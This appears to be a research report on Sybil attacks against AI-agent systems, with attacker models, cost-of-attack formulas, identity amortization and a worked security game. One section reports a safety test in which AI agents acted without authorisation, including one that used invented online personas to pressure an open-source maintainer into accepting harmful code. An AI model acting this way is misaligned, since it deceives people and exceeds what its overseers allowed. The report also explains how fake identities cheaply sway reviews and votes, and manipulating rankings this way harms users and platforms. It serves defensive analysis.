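# Sybil resistance for AI agents: attacker models, the cost of attack and a research programme

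## Sybil attacks, AI agents and the cost of attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants to gain votes, reputation or quotas that it should not have. For example, an online marketplace might list AI agents for hire (software that carries out tasks for a customer with little supervision) and rank them by their average review. One operator sells a translation agent that 40 customers have rated, at an average of 3.2 stars out of 5. If the operator registers 500 copies of one program as reviewers and each gives the agent five stars, the average rises to about 4.9 and the agent climbs to the top of the list. Each review comes from a properly registered account, so inspecting any single review reveals nothing wrong.

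Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) described the attack for peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files and do work for one another. Such networks keep copies of a file on several machines in case one of them fails or cheats, but this does not help if a single party runs all the machines. Reviews have the same weakness, since 540 ratings are better evidence than 40 only if they come from separate raters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. An agent could register itself several times and then fake a consensus, distort a reputation system or sway anything else that depends on how many agents take part. Sybil attacks can also target quotas. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes an attacker who creates many agents to use up a service's storage and bandwidth, so that other users get none.

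### Identities, controllers and principals

An *identity* is anything a system counts as one participant, such as an account, a cryptographic key or a registered agent. A *controller* is the party that directs one or more identities. The marketplace above has 500 new identities and one new controller, but it can count only the identities. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of identities and the number of controllers as different quantities because a system may be unable to tell whether two identities share a controller. The paper calls the controller an "entity".

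A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The principal is usually also the controller, but an attacker can take control through prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in a text that the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the agent's credentials stay valid while it carries out the adversary's instructions. An attacker who did this to 500 agents, each with a different, real principal, would control 500 reviewers, and a rule of one reviewer per person would admit them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts the takeover of other parties' agents as a form of Sybil attack, alongside repeated registration.

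A company may have legitimate reasons to run several agents, such as one for purchasing and another for bookkeeping. Security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but that ratio alone does not show an attack. Running many agents becomes a problem when a system treats their identities as separate participants and gives them power on that basis.

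How much power they get depends on the *influence function*, the rule that turns a set of identities and their resources into power over an outcome. A plain average of reviews is a count-based rule. It gives each identity the same weight, so 500 identities have 500 times the weight of one. A marketplace could instead weight each review by the money the reviewer has spent there. Under that resource-based rule, 500 accounts that have spent $100 in total have the same weight as one account that has spent $100, so an attacker gains no influence by splitting the spending across accounts.

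Many real rules fall in between. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, gives every newcomer a small minimum weight, w_min, and more weight only after other participants have approved its work. A controller with m false identities can therefore add influence only in proportion to m × w_min. If a newcomer weighs a hundredth as much as a trusted reviewer, 500 newcomers equal five trusted reviewers, and 50,000 equal 500. An attacker can start thousands of agents from a script, so a limit on the influence of each identity protects a system only if something also limits the number of identities. The protocol also makes newcomers wait before they gain weight, but the paper rates this as a weak barrier against a patient attacker.

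### Authentication and uniqueness

A marketplace could respond by requiring *authentication*, in which each reviewer shows that it holds a given key or credential. In a common scheme, each account has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives the marketplace when it registers. To post a review, the account computes a signature from the text and the private key, and the marketplace checks the signature against the public key. A successful check shows that whoever posted the review holds the private key and that nobody has altered the text since it was signed.

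The operator of the 500 reviewers can pass this check without breaking any cryptography. A short script generates 500 key pairs in about a second, stores them in one file and signs 500 reviews, all with valid signatures. The check uses only one review, its signature and one public key, so its result cannot depend on whether the same operator controls another account.

*Uniqueness* means that no controller holds more identities than the rules allow. It depends on who controls the whole set of accounts, so inspecting accounts one at a time cannot establish it. Douceur made the same distinction. A hash of a public key, which is a short fingerprint of the key, gives an identity that nobody else can forge and that persists from one message to the next. Douceur observed that most earlier research on electronic identity had concentrated on those two properties "rather than on distinctness". Without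 a central authority to vouch for participants, distinctness is unattainable except under unrealistic assumptions.

A certificate from a trusted issuer helps against Sybil attacks only to the extent that the issuer checks for duplicates. A passport office tries to give each person one passport. A company that certifies any agent whose operator pays the fee will certify 500 agents for the same operator, and each certificate will be genuine. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that an agent's credential can show which model is running and that a trusted operator issued it, but cannot show that the identity is unique across running copies. Their example is a single credential that hundreds of copies present at once to inflate a vote. Counting each credential once would solve this. The "Sybil swarm" described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* is harder to stop, because one adversary runs many distinct agent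 identities, each valid on its own.

The public records now being developed for agents leave this gap open. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the agent card, a file that gives an agent's name, skills, address and authentication method. Agent cards are part of the A2A protocol, which agents use to delegate work to one another. The web standard *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) defines a decentralized identifier (DID) as a text string that leads to a document listing the keys and services of whatever it identifies. Registries such as Ethereum's *ERC-8004* keep an entry for each agent on a blockchain, together with clients' ratings and the results of independent checks.

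Operators write their own agent cards, and no third party has to confirm them. The DID standard lets each party create as many identifiers as it needs, so that people can keep different parts of their lives separate. ERC-8004 acknowledges in its security notes that Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. All of these records help a client find an agent and check its keys, but none establishes that two entries have different controllers.

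### What "agent identity" can name

A rule of "one review per agent" also needs a definition of one agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of what people call an agent's identity, and the table gives marketplace examples.

| Level | Example | What another one takes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights of a language model | A copy of the files |
| Configured agent | A "reviewer" with standing instructions, a persona and permission to post | A copy of a settings file |
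| Running process | One container on a rented server, with a short-lived certificate | Computing time |
| Delegated authority | A token that lets the agent post in a named company's name | A new grant from the company |

Anyone who holds the files can copy the first two freely. Running processes are nearly as easy to multiply, since the same configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. Copies of a container image, a model file or an access key carry no cryptographic mark that distinguishes them. Workload certificates, which an infrastructure service issues to each process after checking its properties, do distinguish processes. They confirm a process's identity but don't show who started the others. Tying a credential to a particular chip makes each copy more expensive, but an attacker can still rent more machines.

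Delegated authority is the only one of the four levels that leads back to a person or an organisation, and copying software does not create more of those. Anyone who copies a simple access token can use it, but the copy does not add a new principal. This makes delegated authority the natural level at which to count. However, one principal can issue any number of grants, so a marketplace that wants one vote per principal has to trace each grant to its source and then establish that the sources are distinct. The second step is the uniqueness problem again, now applied to principals.

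The count depends heavily on the level chosen. The 500 reviewers are one model, one configuration and 500 processes, all with authority from one principal. The operator could also write 500 personas, which would make 500 configurations, or have a single process work through the accounts in turn, which would make one process. Standards groups have not settled which level to use. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, still do not clearly distinguish the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running instance of it.

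### When an attack pays

Even if nobody can rule out false identities, a defender can try to make them unprofitable. Margolin and Levine's *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* takes this economic view and argues that, in many applications, a successful attack may be expensive even where no defence can prevent it.

Let C(g) be the *provisioning cost*, the least a controller must spend to have g identities accepted. Let U(g) be the cost of using those identities until the attack has done its work, and V(g) the value the controller gains from them, over and above what one honest identity would have brought. The attack pays when

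V(g) > C(g) + U(g).

Getting and using identities need separate terms because a system may impose a cost on one and almost none on the other. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Identity Creation* that defences usually impose a cost on creating an identity, while influence tends to go to identities that stay active. In the marketplace, C(g) might include phone numbers or registration fees. U(g) would include the computing time to write 500 plausible reviews and, if only customers may post, 500 purchases.

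According to Margolin and Levine, each combination of application and goal has a critical value, and an attack is worthwhile only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of one identity exceeds it. In the simplest case, success is certain and a goal worth V takes g identities at a total cost of c each. The attack is then worthwhile when V > g × c, or V/c > g, so the critical value is g, the number of identities the attacker needs.

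For a vote, that number follows from the influence function. With N honest identities, g false ones and one vote each, the attacker's share is g/(N + g). Maleki and colleagues, in *Identity Amortization*, solve this for a target share τ and obtain

g = τN/(1 − τ), rounded up.

This is the *Sybil threshold*. Against 1,000 honest voters, an attacker needs 500 false identities to get a third of the votes, 1,000 to get half and 9,000 to get nine tenths. The *cost of attack* is the least an attacker must spend to reach a stated goal. For a third of the votes, this is the cost of getting 500 identities accepted and voting with them. The same formula would be misleading under a resource-based rule, because the attacker has to buy the resource that gives influence, and extra identities add no influence.

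Judging whether an attack is profitable therefore requires estimates of its cost, influence and value. Suppose each of the 500 reviewers costs 50 cents to register and $1.50 to use, for a total of $1,000, and the top place in the ranking brings the operator $4,000 in extra profit before the marketplace removes the reviews. The attack earns $3,000. With a nonrefundable registration fee of $10 per reviewer, the cost rises to $6,000 and the attack loses $2,000. If the marketplace instead charges no fee but weights reviews by money spent, the 500 accounts don't affect the ranking because they have bought nothing, and the operator loses the full $1,000. Under the original rules, the attack loses $700 in a part of the market where the top place is worth only $300.

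Cost, influence and value each require different evidence. A defender can estimate costs from market prices and from measurements of what a system demands of newcomers. The defender can work out influence from the system's rules if they are public, and otherwise needs an experiment. Value is the hardest to estimate because it varies with the attacker. A seller wants profit, while a rival or a government may accept a financial loss to ruin a ranking. Using the cost of attack avoids part of this difficulty, since a defender can calculate the price of a third of the votes without knowing who would want them.

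AI agents lower some of these costs. Otsuka and colleagues write that collusion among people requires finding willing participants, whereas attacks by agents need only enough computing power. *Deliberative Curation* puts the marginal cost of another agent identity near zero. Both claims apply to systems that admit any agent. Where a system requires a phone number, a deposit or a purchase, the attacker has to pay for it whether a person or a program runs the account. How much agents reduce the cost of an attack therefore depends on how much of that cost was human labour, which will vary between systems.

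Research on Sybil resistance for agents has three questions to answer. The first is what the attacker can do, for instance whether it can only register new identities or can also buy old ones and hijack other people's agents. The second is what an attack costs, including the cost of keeping the identities active. The third is which results about human accounts also apply to agents. Many defences against fake accounts rely on the habits and limits of the people who run the accounts, such as the time one person needs to run several convincing accounts at once. A program that runs 500 accounts does not share those limits.

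## Formal models of the attacker

A claim that a system resists Sybil attacks means little unless it specifies what the attacker can do, how much the attacker can spend and what counts as success. In 2002 Douceur addressed the attacker's powers with a model of a peer-to-peer network and four short proofs about what one participant can learn about another. More recent threat models for AI agents describe those powers in more detail but rarely specify the attacker's budget or what counts as success.

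### Douceur's model

Every participant in Douceur's model has one connection to a shared broadcast network. A message from one participant reaches all the others within a known time, and the recipients see only the message itself. Participants can use public-key cryptography to open private channels, but these connect keys, and anyone can make more keys. The model has no direct cables between participants, because a cable would reveal that a distinct machine was at the other end.

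Honest participants follow the protocol and present one identity each. Faulty participants can do anything their computing resources allow. The network delivers every message from an honest participant. These conditions favour the defender more than any real network does, so a defence that fails under them will also fail on the internet.

A participant can learn from a trusted agency, from its own tests or from other participants whether two identities have different controllers. Douceur's proofs cover networks without a trusted agency.

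### Why resource tests must be simultaneous

Without an agency's help, two identities can show that they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone, so each must use up some limited resource. A tester could set each identity its own computing puzzle, ask each to store a large block of random data, or accept only replies that arrive within a short interval. In the puzzle, an identity searches for a text whose hash ends in a given number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected number of attempts, but the tester can still check the answer with one hash.

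The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore present ρ identities, rounded down, because it can do the work of that many such participants. If the weakest honest machine is an old laptop and the attacker owns a server as fast as 40 such laptops, the attacker can present 40 false identities even when the test is run perfectly.

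The test limits the attacker to ρ identities only if every identity takes it at the same time. Suppose the old laptop needs one minute to solve a puzzle. An attacker with one such laptop can solve puzzles for one identity after another and pass 60 tests in an hour. If the tester instead sends every identity a fresh puzzle at noon and stops accepting answers a minute later, the attacker passes only once. Douceur proves that without simultaneous testing, a single attacker can present any number of identities.

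Testing computing speed or bandwidth does not solve this problem, since both become available again as soon as a test ends. Storage is more promising because a tester can keep asking for random excerpts of the data it handed out and drop any identity that cannot produce them. However, the test works only if the data fills most of a participant's storage, which leaves little room for anything else.

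### Why vouching fails

Participants in a large network cannot all test one another, so a system might accept any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. With q = 5, a lone attacker with five laptops' worth of computing power can pass five simultaneous tests, and those five identities can then vouch for 5,000 more that never take a test. In general, a group of attackers can present unlimited identities if it has at least q members. A smaller group can do so if its combined resources equal those of q of the weakest participants, plus one more for each attacker. (The extra allowance covers rounding, since each attacker may have a fraction of a laptop's power left over.)

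Honest members can also let in false identities if they run their tests at different times. Suppose a network has 1,000 honest members and q is again 5. An attacker with one old laptop divides the members into 200 groups of five and passes each group's tests in turn, using a new identity for each group. Every member runs one proper test, yet the attacker ends up with 200 identities that have five vouchers each. These extra identities reduce the number of attackers that a network can tolerate. If each faulty participant can present ten identities, a network that can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty can tolerate only a thirtieth of its participants being faulty.

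To prevent this, all members would have to test all newcomers at the same time, and each newcomer would have to answer all the testers at once. Douceur shows that puzzles make this possible. An honest participant can merge many puzzles into one and answer all the testers with a single solution, and a tester can catch an attacker who merges the puzzles for two false identities. Storage tests can't be merged in this way, because every bit that a participant stores for one tester takes up space needed for the others.

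Resource tests and vouching can therefore prevent Sybil attacks only under three conditions. All participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test all identities at the same time, and the required number of vouchers must exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur concludes that a large system cannot assume or create these conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers that mention the attack. It found that researchers still proposed resource tests more often than any other solution, and that no general solution existed.

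### What a trusted authority changes

If an authority gives each party exactly one identity, participants need none of these tests and only have to check its certificates. The authority must then tell parties apart itself, but it can use evidence that other participants lack, such as a meeting in person.

Some systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's examples include CFS, a storage network that identified each machine partly by its internet address and so relied on ICANN, which coordinates the allocation of addresses. A proposed change to internet addressing, meant to protect users' privacy, would have removed much of that central allocation, and CFS's protection with it. An agent marketplace that admits one agent per phone number relies on telephone companies in the same way, and a change in how they sell numbers could undo its defence.

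### Assumptions that agents strain

Douceur's proofs still hold for agents, because they apply to anything that sends messages, but agents make his conditions harder to meet. Participants' resources are even less equal when anyone can rent computing power by the minute. An attacker could rent 500 machines for the one minute a simultaneous test lasts, which would cost 50 cents at an illustrative price of six cents per machine-hour. Simultaneous tests are easier to organise with agents, because a server can answer at noon every day while a home computer may be switched off, but short rentals cancel much of that benefit.

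Douceur also divides participants into honest and faulty ones at the outset. But an agent can become faulty after admission, for example through prompt injection or when its operator swaps in another model, and a test at admission does not protect against this. The assumption of one identity per honest participant also does not fit a company that legitimately runs several agents. For agents, an identity is false only relative to a rule about how many identities each controller may hold.

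Agents weaken the limit of human effort most. Douceur's paper opens with a line from Judith Donath's work on identity in online communities, which reports the claim that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". *The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) argues that much of online security depended on that limit. A convincing approach to one target could take weeks of manual research, so attackers could deceive a few people convincingly or many people crudely. The paper argues that agents remove this trade-off and bring the cost of each further target close to zero. It reasons from how such attacks work and does not measure the cost. Its argument is strongest for labour and does not extend to fees or deposits.

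### Threat models written for agents

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* organises its threats with STRIDE, a standard checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The attacker can see all network traffic, and it can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, but it cannot break standard cryptography. The paper proves, in a theorem on "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", that an attacker without an agent's private key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent. A remark after the proof restricts the result to impersonation.

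The paper relies on the transaction fee, or "gas", that a blockchain charges for each registration to deter the mass creation of new identities. It calls high-volume registration prohibitively expensive but gives no figure, and this claim is hard to reconcile with its assumption that the attacker can register identifiers at negligible cost. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a rough figure in *AgentDID*. They built an identity system for agents on an Ethereum test network and found that gas cost less than one dollar. Even at a dollar each, 500 identities would cost $500, an eighth of what the top place was worth in the marketplace example.

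Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who corrupts any set of agents and the network, and who tries to pass off a false identity or misreport an agent's state, such as its workload or the tools it can use. An agent checks another by sending it a fresh random number to sign together with its credentials, and may also set it a timed task that requires particular tools. The system counts as secure if no efficient attacker can make an honest verifier accept a forged identity or a false state, except with negligible probability. Xu and colleagues prove that a successful attacker would have to break one of the system's building blocks, for instance by forging a signature.

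As with ordinary authentication, an operator with 500 properly registered reviewers passes every check, and the system still meets its definition of security. The timed task resembles one of Douceur's resource tests, but it would not expose the operator either. Verifiers set it just before they deal with a particular agent, so one running process could answer for all 500 identities in turn.

Research on the cost of influence instead assumes that identities cost nothing. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) describes an "identity-unbounded" attacker that can create, retire and coordinate any number of identities at negligible cost. Influence comes from a resource such as computing power or money, and the attacker is limited only by the properties of that resource, such as whether it can be moved between identities or reused later. To succeed, the attacker must hold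 as much influence as s independent participants in every one of T successive periods. The model is used to find the least the attacker would have to spend to do this.

This defines success, but calculating the attacker's share of a vote also requires the number of honest voters. The model also has no issuers. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that people can resell verified identities and that owners can rent out device attestations (a device's signed statements about itself), but they leave open how much this would weaken their results.

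| Model | Attacker's powers | Limits on the attacker | Defender's goal | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who is the 'I' in AI?* | Sees all traffic; registers valid identifiers and copies models at negligible cost | Cannot break standard cryptography | Prevent the six STRIDE threats, including impersonation and flooding | A budget, the size of the registration fee, and the number of false identities that counts as success |
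| AgentDID, by Xu and colleagues | Corrupts agents and the network; replays credentials; misreports an agent's state | Efficient computation only; controllers and issuers do their part correctly | Make the acceptance of a forged identity or false state negligibly likely | A budget, corrupt issuers, and success through many genuine identities |
| *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, by Maleki and colleagues | Creates and coordinates any number of identities; pools and reuses resources | The properties of the resource that gives influence | Make the cost of influence grow in proportion to its amount and duration | A fixed budget, the honest population, issuers and detection |

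A marketplace cannot use any of these models to work out whether an attacker with $1,000 could take a third of the votes by next month. For that, a single model would need to include the attacker's budget, target share and deadline, as well as how far to trust the issuers.

### When issuers do not cooperate

The trust that AgentDID places in issuers is common. *Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that recent proposals for agent identity all assume an issuer who is willing to cooperate. It includes signed agent cards, registries of decentralized identifiers and schemes run by model providers. The paper calls this assumption a safety vulnerability in its own right and describes four cases in which cooperation fails:

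- An open-source model may have no provider at all.
- A laboratory may cooperate only in part and be more open about some things than others.
- A provider may want to prevent anyone from tracing its agents.
- The people involved may be in a jurisdiction beyond the regulator's reach.

The paper argues that attribution, liability, audit and deterrence all fail in these cases, just when they matter most. Each case also makes Sybil attacks harder to detect. For example, anyone with the files of an open-source model can run 500 copies on rented machines, and no model provider has customer records linking the copies.

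The best reply to this critique is that a verifier can turn an attacker away without the attacker's cooperation. In AgentDID, each verifier keeps its own list of trusted issuers and rejects credentials from anyone else. An agent without an acceptable credential gets no access, and the verifier does not have to find out who runs it. This works well against Sybil attacks, because the attacker needs the system to count its identities. It does not help trace an agent that has caused harm somewhere that did not require admission, so the critique still applies to attribution and liability.

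Refusing every agent without a credential would shut out honest users of open-source models. A verifier could instead limit the influence of these agents, as *Deliberative Curation* does by giving each newcomer a small weight. But when new identities are almost free, the limit has to apply to the whole group. Suppose agents without credentials may together cast at most 10% of the votes. If 50 of them are honest and an attacker adds 5,000 more, the attacker gets almost the entire 10%, leaving the honest agents with about 0.1% of the votes.

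Zafar and colleagues suggest that platforms could depend less on issuers by treating every participant as suspect and evaluating its actions instead of its identity. This could work for a request to transfer money, which a bank can assess on its merits. It is less useful for votes and ratings, because a false five-star review can look exactly like an honest one.

The reply also fails if an issuer on the verifier's list is careless or corrupt, so an attacker model has to state how many trusted issuers the attacker may control.

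### When the attacker is an agent

In most threat models, a person or company directs the false identities, but in a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026, an agent created fake identities without specific prompting. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious of these, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a piece of open-source software and used invented online personas to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

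The test cannot show how often agents would take unauthorised actions in ordinary use. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, AISI asked for "caution and nuance" because choices in the test's design had encouraged the behaviour, but it also called the incident the clearest real-world sign it had seen of risks from autonomy and deception. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

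The case differs from the usual picture of a Sybil attacker. The principal was a government institute with a legitimate purpose, so a background check on it would have found nothing wrong. A cap on identities per principal could still have helped if the website could trace the accounts to the institute. The agent also had no money or equipment of its own. Its powers came from the tools the institute gave it, including internet access, which Scientific American reports was on deliberately. In a formal model, such an attacker's budget is whatever the principal lets the agent spend.

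The number of attackers is also unclear. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that agents used GitHub accounts that other agents had created and coordinated across separate runs of the test. Counting each run as a separate attacker would miss this. Douceur's result on vouching already allows for a group of faulty participants who pool their resources, and agents that share accounts fit that description.

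Finally, the threshold formula for votes does not apply because the agent wanted one person's approval, for which a few convincing accounts might be enough. GitHub's rules did not prevent the attempt. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that GitHub confirmed a breach of its terms of service, but the agents had already created and used the accounts by then.

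### A security game for agent identities

Cryptographers often define security as a game between an attacker and a defender, with fixed rules and a winning condition. The definition below is this report's own and combines elements of the models above. A referee knows who controls every identity (the ground truth), while the defender has to rely on what it can observe. The attacker may be a person, an agent or a group that shares credentials. Its identities include any agents it hijacks, for as long as it controls them. The attacker cannot break standard cryptography.

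1. The defender publishes its rules for admitting identities, removing them and giving them influence. The attacker chooses which issuers to corrupt, up to a stated number.
2. In each round, honest controllers and the attacker obtain credentials and present identities. The referee deducts everything the attacker spends from its budget.
3. The defender admits, refuses or removes identities on the basis of what it can observe. The remaining identities act, and the referee works out the attacker's share of influence.
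4. After the last round, the attacker wins if it has met the winning condition without exceeding its budget.

A system is secure against a budget B if no attacker with that budget wins with probability above ε, a small number that the defender fixes in advance. The system must also accept at least a share 1 − δ of honest controllers, since it could otherwise defeat every attacker by refusing everyone. The cost of attack is the smallest budget with which some attacker wins with probability above ε. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki and colleagues calculate the cost of a Sybil threshold by assuming that the system accepts every identity the attacker pays for. The game does not make that assumption, so a defender can gain from better admission checks or detection.

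For example, consider a council of agents that votes once a week on the rules of a marketplace. The prices are invented.

| Element | What the definition must state | Value for the council |
|---|---|---|
| Honest population | The number of honest controllers and of identities each may hold | 60 controllers with one identity each; 12 of them join in the first week |
| Influence function | How identities turn into power | One vote per accepted identity |
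| Budget | The most the attacker can spend in total | $200 |
| Time horizon | The number of rounds | Four weekly votes |
| Issuers | Who issues credentials and how many may be corrupt | Three issuers that charge $5 per credential; none or one is corrupt |
| Transfer | Whether holders can lend or sell credentials, and at what price | No sales; either no lending, or lending at $2 a week |
| Observation | What each side can see | Both sides see each identity's issuer, joining date and votes |
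| Winning condition | The share of influence and how long the attacker must hold it | At least a third of the votes in all four weeks |
| Honest acceptance | The share of honest controllers that the system must admit | 95%, so δ is 5% |

The entries would be different for other systems. For example, an attacker targeting ratings in an ERC-8004 registry might aim for a certain average score, and a defender that can link agents by their behaviour would observe more.

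A rule change in the council needs more than two thirds of the votes, so an attacker with a third can block every change. Against 60 honest votes, the Sybil threshold is (1/3 × 60)/(2/3) = 30 identities. Running each one costs ten cents a week in computing, so 30 identities cost $12 over four weeks.

Suppose first that all three issuers are honest and nobody lends credentials. Each issuer gives a controller only one credential, but the issuers do not compare their records, so the attacker can get one from each. Its three identities have 3 of 63 votes, or just under 5%, and it could not reach a third of the votes however much it spent.

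If holders who do not vote in the council will lend their credentials, the attacker can borrow the other 27. It pays $15 for its own three credentials, $216 to borrow 27 for four weeks and $12 for computing. The total of $243 exceeds the budget, so the council is secure. If the attacker needed to block only three votes, the total would be $186 and the attack would succeed.

A corrupt issuer changes the result even without lending. The attacker buys 30 credentials from the issuer for $150 and spends $12 on computing. For this total of $162, the attacker can block all four votes and have $38 left.

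The council might notice that 42 identities joined in the first week and that most came from the same issuer. Refusing all 42 would stop the attack but also shut out 12 of the 60 honest controllers, or 20%. If the honest newcomers were spread evenly across the three issuers, refusing only the identities from the suspicious issuer would shut out four of them, or about 7% of honest controllers. That still exceeds the 5% limit, so the council would need further evidence to separate the four honest newcomers from the 30 false ones.

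## What a false identity costs when resources can be shared

In the council example, every credential cost $5 and supported one agent, so the attacker's spending on credentials was proportional to the number of false agents. Margolin and Levine also assumed a price per identity in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* (2008). In their model, an attack is profitable only if V/c, the value of the goal divided by the cost of one identity, exceeds a critical value. If the attack is certain to succeed, the critical value is the number of identities needed.

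The same reasoning extends to attacks that may fail. Suppose g identities succeed with probability s(g). The attacker expects to gain s(g) × V and spends g × c, so the attack is profitable when V/c > g/s(g). The critical value of V/c is the smallest value of g/s(g), because the attacker can choose g.

For example, a marketplace with 1,000 honest agents might settle each dispute by drawing one agent at random as arbiter. An attacker with g false agents wins the draw with probability g/(1,000 + g), so g/s(g) is 1,000 + g. This is smallest for a single false agent, so the critical value is 1,001. If the marketplace instead lets a third of the votes block a decision, the critical value is 500. At the same price per identity, the prize must be about twice as large to attract an attacker under the random draw as under the voting rule.

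Both results, and the recurring charge that Margolin and Levine propose as a deterrent, assume that the attacker pays c again for every identity. But one phone number can often verify several accounts, and one internet address can host several servers. An attacker who shares resources across identities pays less for each one than the defender intended.

### One credential for several agents

Maleki and colleagues call this saving *identity amortization*. They define it as occurring when the cheapest way to support a set of identities costs strictly less than the cheapest way to support them without sharing any resource between them. Both costs are calculated with the same resources and prices, so a discount for buying 500 separate credentials does not count. The attacker could get that discount without sharing anything.

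In the simplest version of the model, a resource costs K and supports up to m identities. Each identity also has a cost c that it cannot share. If every identity has its own resource, g identities cost

g(K + c).

An attacker who shares will fill each resource before buying the next. This takes g/m resources, rounded up, so the bill is

K⌈g/m⌉ + gc,

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ stand for rounding up.

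Suppose an attacker wants a third of the votes in a marketplace with 1,000 honest agents and one vote per agent. By the threshold formula, it needs 500 false agents. Suppose also that a credential costs $20 and supports 10 agents, and that registering each agent costs another $0.05 (these prices are invented). The attacker buys 50 credentials for $1,000 and registers 500 agents for $25, a total of $1,025. A defender who assumed that each agent needed its own credential would have estimated 500 × $20.05, or $10,025, which is about 9.8 times the actual cost.

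The saving is K(g − ⌈g/m⌉), here $9,000, and does not depend on c. The unshared cost c does limit the defender's error relative to the true cost. As the number of identities grows, the ratio of the bill without sharing to the bill with sharing approaches (K + c)/(K/m + c), which is never more than m. If registration cost $5 per agent instead of $0.05, the ratio would fall from 9.8 to 3.6.

The error can be much larger for a single extra agent. The attacker's 501st agent needs a new credential and costs $20.05, but the next nine cost five cents each. An estimate of $20.05 for each of those nine is 401 times the actual cost. A company that bought a credential for three bookkeeping agents could likewise add seven false reviewers for 35 cents. A small attack may therefore be cheapest for existing customers with spare capacity, even where it would be expensive for a newcomer.

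All of this applies to count-based rules. If the marketplace weighted votes by money spent, sharing credentials would make the attacker's agents cheaper but would not reduce the spending needed for a given voting weight. Where influence comes from a resource with running costs, sharing servers or staff could also lower those costs, which favours large operators.

### When sharing starts to pay

An attacker can often satisfy a requirement in several ways. Suppose the marketplace also accepts a basic credential that costs $6 and supports one agent. An honest user with one agent will buy it. An attacker with two or three agents will buy one for each, since three basic credentials cost $18 and the shared one costs $20. With four agents, the basic credentials cost $24, so sharing is cheaper.

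Maleki and colleagues prove that this crossing point, the *onset*, depends only on prices and capacities. Let K_min be the price of the cheapest credential that a single agent could use. A larger credential is worth sharing only if its price per agent, when full, is below K_min. For each credential i that passes this test, the onset is

⌊K_i/K_min⌋ + 1,

with ⌊ ⌋ standing for rounding down, and the lowest such number is the onset for the whole set. Here it is ⌊20/6⌋ + 1 = 4. The saving then persists for every larger number of agents, because an attacker can always take one shared credential and cover any agents left over with basic ones. The cost c plays no part in the onset, since the attacker pays it for each agent either way.

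The largest error, E, also has a simple formula. If ρ* is the lowest price per agent of any full credential, then

E = (K_min + c)/(ρ* + c).

The shared credential costs $2 per agent when full, so E = 6.05/2.05, or about 2.95. An attacker reaches this limit whenever it fills every credential exactly, as it does with 500 agents. The defender would then estimate a cost of $3,025, while the attacker's real cost is still $1,025. Adding the basic credential has made the defender's estimate more accurate without making the attack more expensive.

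Limiting the number of agents on each credential can remove the discount altogether. The highest limit that does so is one below the onset, which here is three. At three agents, the $20 credential costs $6.67 per agent, so the attacker saves nothing over buying basic ones. At four it would cost $5 per agent, and sharing would save money again. A user with one agent pays $6.05 with or without the limit.

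The marketplace might try raising prices instead. If it charged $8 for the basic credential, every honest user with one agent would pay $2 more, but the attacker would still pay $1,025 because it buys only shared credentials. Maleki and colleagues call such pricing regressive, and here it raises the error factor from 2.95 to 3.93. Charging $30 for the shared credential works better, since it raises the attacker's cost to $1,525 and costs the single-agent user nothing. Raising that price further can't push the attacker's cost above $3,025, because the attacker can switch to basic credentials for that amount.

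The sharing limit also can't raise the attacker's cost above the full price per agent, which may still be too low. If a third of the votes is worth $4,000, the attack makes a $975 profit with the safe limit in place. To make the attack more expensive, the marketplace would have to raise a cost that every agent bears. Each extra dollar of registration fee would cost the attacker $500 and the honest single-agent user $1.

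### Phone-verified accounts

Maleki and colleagues tested the model on real prices from a study of the black market for Google accounts. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 accounts from merchants and examined another 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Google had asked for a phone number at registration for all of these accounts, but the merchants still sold them for $85 to $500 per thousand.

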